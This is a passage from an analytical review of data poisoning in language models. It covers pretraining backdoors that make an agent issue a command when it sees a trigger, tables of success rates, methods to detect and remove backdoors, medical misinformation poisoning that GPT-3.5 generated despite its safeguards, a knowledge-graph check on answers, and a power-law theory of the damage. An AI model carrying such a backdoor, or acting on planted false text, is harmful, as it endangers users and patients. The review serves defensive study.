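| Parameters | Ordinary string, at least once in 32 | Ordinary string, single answers | Rare string, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single answers |
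|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the count over 32 answers by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a trigger that many users supply. But the count overstates the effectiveness of an attack that depends on one visitor to one planted web page, for which the single-answer rate is more informative.

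The successes also cluster on a minority of prompts. In one run with the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in 4% of single answers. If every prompt had carried the same 4% risk, about 73% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 answers, but only 20% did.

Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor and made it more apparent. With the ordinary string, the largest model's score rose from 30% after pretraining, when it hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, to 92% after supervised fine-tuning. The two later stages barely changed the score. Models trained without poison never issued the command. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger, and matched the clean models on ordinary tasks.

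The wording of the poison made a large difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which the agent responds to the trigger, much as Zhang and colleagues' poison had. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as fact, in ordinary prose. With the ordinary string, the largest model scored 3.2% after training on the first kind and 92.7% after the second. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training can overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief. If so, the form of the poison may partly explain earlier failures to make backdoors survive post-training.

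The attack's success rate rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. The evidence for that forecast is weak, because it comes from only three model sizes, the largest far smaller than a commercial model. Repeated runs also varied widely. With the ordinary string, the success rate on the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%.

### Lower rates, and 250 documents again

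In these main runs, models of every size were trained on the same amount of clean text and poison. Like the 2024 study, the runs don't test whether an attacker needs a constant number of documents. They also used a lot of poison, with 0.1% of the data amounting to about 500,000 short documents.

Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts in a series of single runs, training each model on an amount of text suited to its size (15, 40 or 100 billion tokens). The table gives the scores over 32 answers after all post-training.

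| Parameters | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | At least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0% |
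| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Rare | 250 | 0.0003% and 0.0001% | 0% |
| All three sizes | Ordinary | 250 | 0.0003% to 0.00005% | 0% |

The first three rows come closest to a test of the constant-number claim, because the number of poisoned documents stays at 50,000 while the clean text grows. The scores rise and then fall, so they support neither a constant number nor a constant rate. The largest model scored slightly higher with 2,500 poisoned documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. The 1.4% score for 2,500 documents is about 14 prompts out of 1,000, so some trace of the backdoor can survive a very low poisoning rate, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

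With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs. This is consistent with the earlier success with gibberish, because here the agent had to learn an exact command rather than just lose coherence, and it was tested after three stages of clean training. The documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained roughly 50,000 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish attack. But the failures do show that 250 documents aren't always enough to backdoor a finished assistant.

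### Looking for triggers in a finished model

Trigger reconstruction, arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, is impractical for language models because nobody can search all possible texts. Ordinary security software doesn't help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware hidden in a model's files, which a scanner can look for, from a backdoor that exists only in the weights and involves no malicious code.

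Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at the company (2026) describe a way to search for a backdoor's trigger less blindly in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so a defender can first get a model to repeat pieces of that data, which may include the trigger. The second step uses the unusual patterns that a trigger produces in the model's output probabilities and in its attention heads, the components that relate each token to earlier ones.

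According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass the test about a quarter of the time, yet it would raise hundreds of false alarms on a hosting site with thousands of models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also designed their method for sleeper-agent backdoors. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens may not have memorised them well enough to repeat them.

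Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. A trigger such as "the year is 2028" can be expressed in many ways, so there may be no single phrase to recover. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful behaviour to the situation that sets it off. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still describes triggers that vary with the input or depend on its features as difficult to detect.

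The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produces groups of phrases related to a backdoor's trigger. On an open copy of a sleeper agent that reacts to a deployment marker, the top group consisted of phrases about deployment. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but they showed what kind of trigger to look for, which could help a defender.

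Other researchers use known triggers, often for harmless backdoors, to study what happens inside a model. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open model, planted a Latin phrase during pretraining that makes it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how attention heads in the first fifth of the model's layers combine the phrase's separate tokens. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which examined language switching in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, found internal features that almost perfectly distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it. Switching those features off doesn't necessarily disable the backdoor, because other features may control the change of language.

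It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) first plants more backdoors, with known triggers, which makes the model's internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors more similar. It then trains the model to respond normally to the known triggers, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. The reported average attack success rate after treatment is 4.41%, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. That rate could still be too high for an agent that encounters its trigger thousands of times.

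Hu and colleagues recommend a defence that works whatever the trigger is. An agent can do damage only by carrying out an action, so its operator can restrict which commands it may run, isolate it from the rest of the machine, or require a person to approve risky actions. These restrictions protect against a backdoored agent that issues a dangerous command, but not against a chatbot whose harmful output is the text itself.

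## Medical misinformation in training text: poisoning without a trigger

False training text about an ordinary subject can mislead anyone who asks about it, without the planted string or file path that triggers a backdoor in a language model. Similarly, an image model poisoned with Nightshade draws a cat for anyone who types "dog". Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with medical misinformation in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Harmful answers became more common when only 0.001% of a model's training text was false, and standard medical benchmarks didn't reveal the damage.

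An attacker with data-only access puts false articles online and waits for a crawler to collect them. She may hide the text in a page's code so that visitors never see it. By contrast, Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, which requires access to the model itself (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024).

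### Where the medical text comes from

Alber and colleagues searched the Pile, a public collection of training text, for 60 medical concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology site TechSpot, the concepts appeared more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of the Pile's documents. That is an average of over 200,000 mentions per concept, but the distribution is uneven, as it is for nouns in image captions. Depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common concepts, and the names of particular drugs were among the rarest.

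The researchers then sorted the Pile's sources by whether a stranger could add misinformation to them if someone rebuilt the collection today. They classed research papers, court opinions and books published before 1919 as stable. The vulnerable sources included Common Crawl (a huge copy of the open web), GitHub, discussion forums and user-uploaded subtitles. Most mentions of the medical concepts came from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical research, but Common Crawl contributed a significant share.

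This division involves some judgement. Alber and colleagues counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors remove vandalism, but they acknowledge that a well-timed edit could get into a snapshot, as Carlini and colleagues had shown. Stable sources can also contain bad advice. PubMed, for example, includes old papers that recommend treatments doctors have abandoned.

### Training on false articles

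GPT-3.5 wrote the misinformation despite its safeguards. The researchers attacked ten concepts in each field and left the others as controls. They generated 5,000 articles per concept, or 50,000 per field, for less than $100 per field. The articles averaged 600 tokens and imitated medical research.

The main experiment used models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One model had only clean data. In the other six, false articles about one of the fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. The study's supplement shows that these rates are shares of all training text, although TechSpot describes them as shares of the text about the attacked field. At 1%, a model was trained on about 314 million poisoned tokens. The 50,000 articles contain roughly a tenth as many, so each article was presumably used about ten times.

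To test the models, the researchers gave them unfinished phrases about a concept's symptoms, risks or treatment, often using a synonym for the concept. Clinicians read hundreds of the completed passages from the clean and poisoned models and judged whether each passage could harm a patient.

At 0.5% and 1%, the poisoned models gave more harmful answers about the attacked concepts and, to the researchers' surprise, about medical concepts that the false articles hadn't targeted. Nightshade's damage also spread to related words, but in the medical experiment the amount of poison may be part of the explanation. Documents that mention any of the 60 concepts make up only 4.5% of the collection, so poisoning 1% of all training text is a lot by comparison.

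The researchers then tried much lower rates, using misinformation about vaccines. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, says that over 10% of answers were wrong when 0.01% of the training data was false. TechSpot reports over 7% when the rate was 0.001%. Both figures count all wrong answers, including mistakes that a clean model would also make.

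The researchers compared poisoned and clean versions of a larger model, with 4 billion parameters and about 100 billion training tokens. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes their finding that replacing one million of those tokens with vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This almost certainly means 4.8 percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, a relative increase of 4.8% would raise that to only 10.5%, and the researchers would have needed tens of thousands of answers to detect the difference.

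The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost five dollars to generate. Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than 100 dollars. Neither price includes getting the articles into a training set. Both the training text and the number of articles are 20 times larger, so the estimate also assumes that the attacker has to keep the poisoning rate at 0.001%.

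### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. The benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, some from medical exams and others about research abstracts. They cover medicine broadly, so few questions would concern an attacked concept. One has only 272 questions, so chance alone can easily move its score by two or three percentage points.

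Models this small also probably do little better than guessing on medical exams, so poisoning could hardly lower their scores. The result therefore doesn't show that a benchmark would fail to detect the same damage in a large commercial model. It does support the conclusion in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence of safety. According to the review, poisoning is often a less pressing threat than malicious instructions hidden in documents that a deployed system retrieves.

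Alber and colleagues also tried to repair poisoned models. They told the 4-billion-parameter model to follow the best medical evidence, and separately tested adding a related PubMed abstract to each prompt. They also took a model whose training data was 0.1% poisoned and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced the harmful answers. But the models had never learned to follow instructions or use supplied documents, and the search returned only nine different abstracts, so the results are weak evidence about what would work on a finished assistant.

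### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The researchers' proposed defence checks what the model writes and doesn't require finding the poison. It uses a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact links two concepts through a relationship. For example, an entry might link a drug to a disease through "may treat". The graph used in the main tests, BIOS, had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts, which software had extracted from PubMed.

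The check works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and puts each into the three-part form.
2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches matches the terms to those in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for the resulting fact in the graph. It reverses the verdict for negative claims, such as one that aspirin does not treat a certain kind of stroke.
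4. If the graph doesn't support a claim, the program flags the passage as potentially harmful.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. NYU Langone, the research team's medical centre, says it works with any language model, in near real time on ordinary hardware. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) cites the check's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as 85.7%.

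The supplement also reports a precision of 80.3% and an accuracy of 78.1%, which make these scores look less impressive. Together, the figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Flagging every passage would have produced an F1 score of about 83%. If 50 of 1,000 answers from a deployed model were harmful, the check would catch about 46 but also flag more than 500 harmless answers.

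Many false alarms probably come from the extraction step and from gaps in the graph, because the check treats any claim it can't find there as suspect. When the researchers tested the check on claims taken from the graph and scrambled versions of them, it had an F1 score of 99.3%. With a different graph, from the US National Institutes of Health, it recognised only about 11% of true claims. The check would flag a new treatment as misinformation until someone added it to the graph, and it might still pass an outdated one.

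### The number of articles or their share

Alber and colleagues showed that a low poisoning rate can be enough, but not whether the attacker needs a certain number of articles or share of the text. They varied the amount of poison but didn't test whether clean text dilutes misinformation, which would have required holding the poison fixed while changing the amount of clean text about the same concept. The study also doesn't identify a lower bound, as Ars Technica observed in a passage quoted by Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*.

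The smaller models were trained on about 24 tokens per parameter and the larger ones on 26, slightly above the usual recommendation of 20, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the result. Comparing the two sizes wouldn't settle the question about counts, because the larger models also used a different learning-rate schedule.

Misinformation that occurs naturally in training data provides some evidence. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) asked open models about 12 disputed medical claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism, and searched the models' training data for documents about them. How often a model repeated a claim correlated more strongly with the share of those documents that supported it than with their raw number. This is only a correlation across a dozen claims, but it fits the Nightshade experiments, in which the amount of poison needed grew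 in proportion to the amount of clean data on the concept. If the same holds for planted misinformation, a rarely discussed drug would be an easier target than vaccines.

### A power law for general damage

Poison can also make a model slightly worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (September 2026) measured this in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, using models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their poison consisted of imitation conversations with a trigger, followed by random characters or French text. They tested only how well the models predicted clean text, not whether the trigger worked.

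Let ε be the poisoning rate and Δ the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, compared with a model trained in the same way without poison. The results approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

C and a are constants fitted to the data. Under such a law, doubling the poisoning rate always multiplies the damage by 2ᵃ, so the damage doubles if a is 1 and quadruples if a is 2.

A simple argument predicts that a should be 2. Suppose a model has one weight w, and its loss is w² on clean text and (w − 1)² on poison. Clean training sets w to 0. With poison at rate ε, training minimises

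(1 − ε)w² + ε(w − 1)²

The minimum is at w = ε, where the loss on clean text is ε². One per cent poison therefore raises the clean loss by 0.0001, and two per cent raises it by 0.0004. Halder and colleagues prove that the clean loss also grows quadratically for any number of weights if the loss changes smoothly and clean training has reached a proper minimum. Their measured exponents weren't whole numbers, so at least one of these conditions must fail in practice.

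They suggest that the reason is unfinished training. Some combinations of weights hardly affect the loss, so the model learns them very slowly. Longer training reduces the error that remains on clean text, but it also lets the poison influence more of these slow combinations. If the remaining error shrinks with training time T as T^(−β) and the poison's influence grows as T^γ, the exponent at the point where the two effects balance is

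a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β = 1 and γ = 0.5, for example, a is 4/3, and doubling the poison multiplies the damage by about 2.5. This explanation depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues haven't confirmed for real language models, including that training stops near the balance point. The measured exponent also changed during training and with model size.

The law may not hold at very low poisoning rates. Halder and colleagues also studied a simplified model that they could solve exactly, in which the exponent depends on the amount of clean data for each feature the model learns. A single poisoned sample can overwhelm the clean samples for a feature if there are few of them, whereas many clean samples dilute it. In one version, the damage grows with the square root of the poisoning rate when clean samples are scarce, and in direct proportion to the rate when they are plentiful. If clean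 samples are scarce, cutting the poisoning rate a hundredfold would therefore reduce the damage only tenfold.

General damage and medical misinformation are different outcomes, so the power law doesn't predict how many false articles an attacker needs. A model can learn a false claim about vaccines and still predict nearly all other text as well as before. If general damage were proportional to the poisoning rate, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.001% would make the damage a thousand times smaller, probably too small for any benchmark to detect.

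The law is also compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that planting a trigger takes a roughly constant number of documents, since clean text can dilute the general damage without weakening the trigger.
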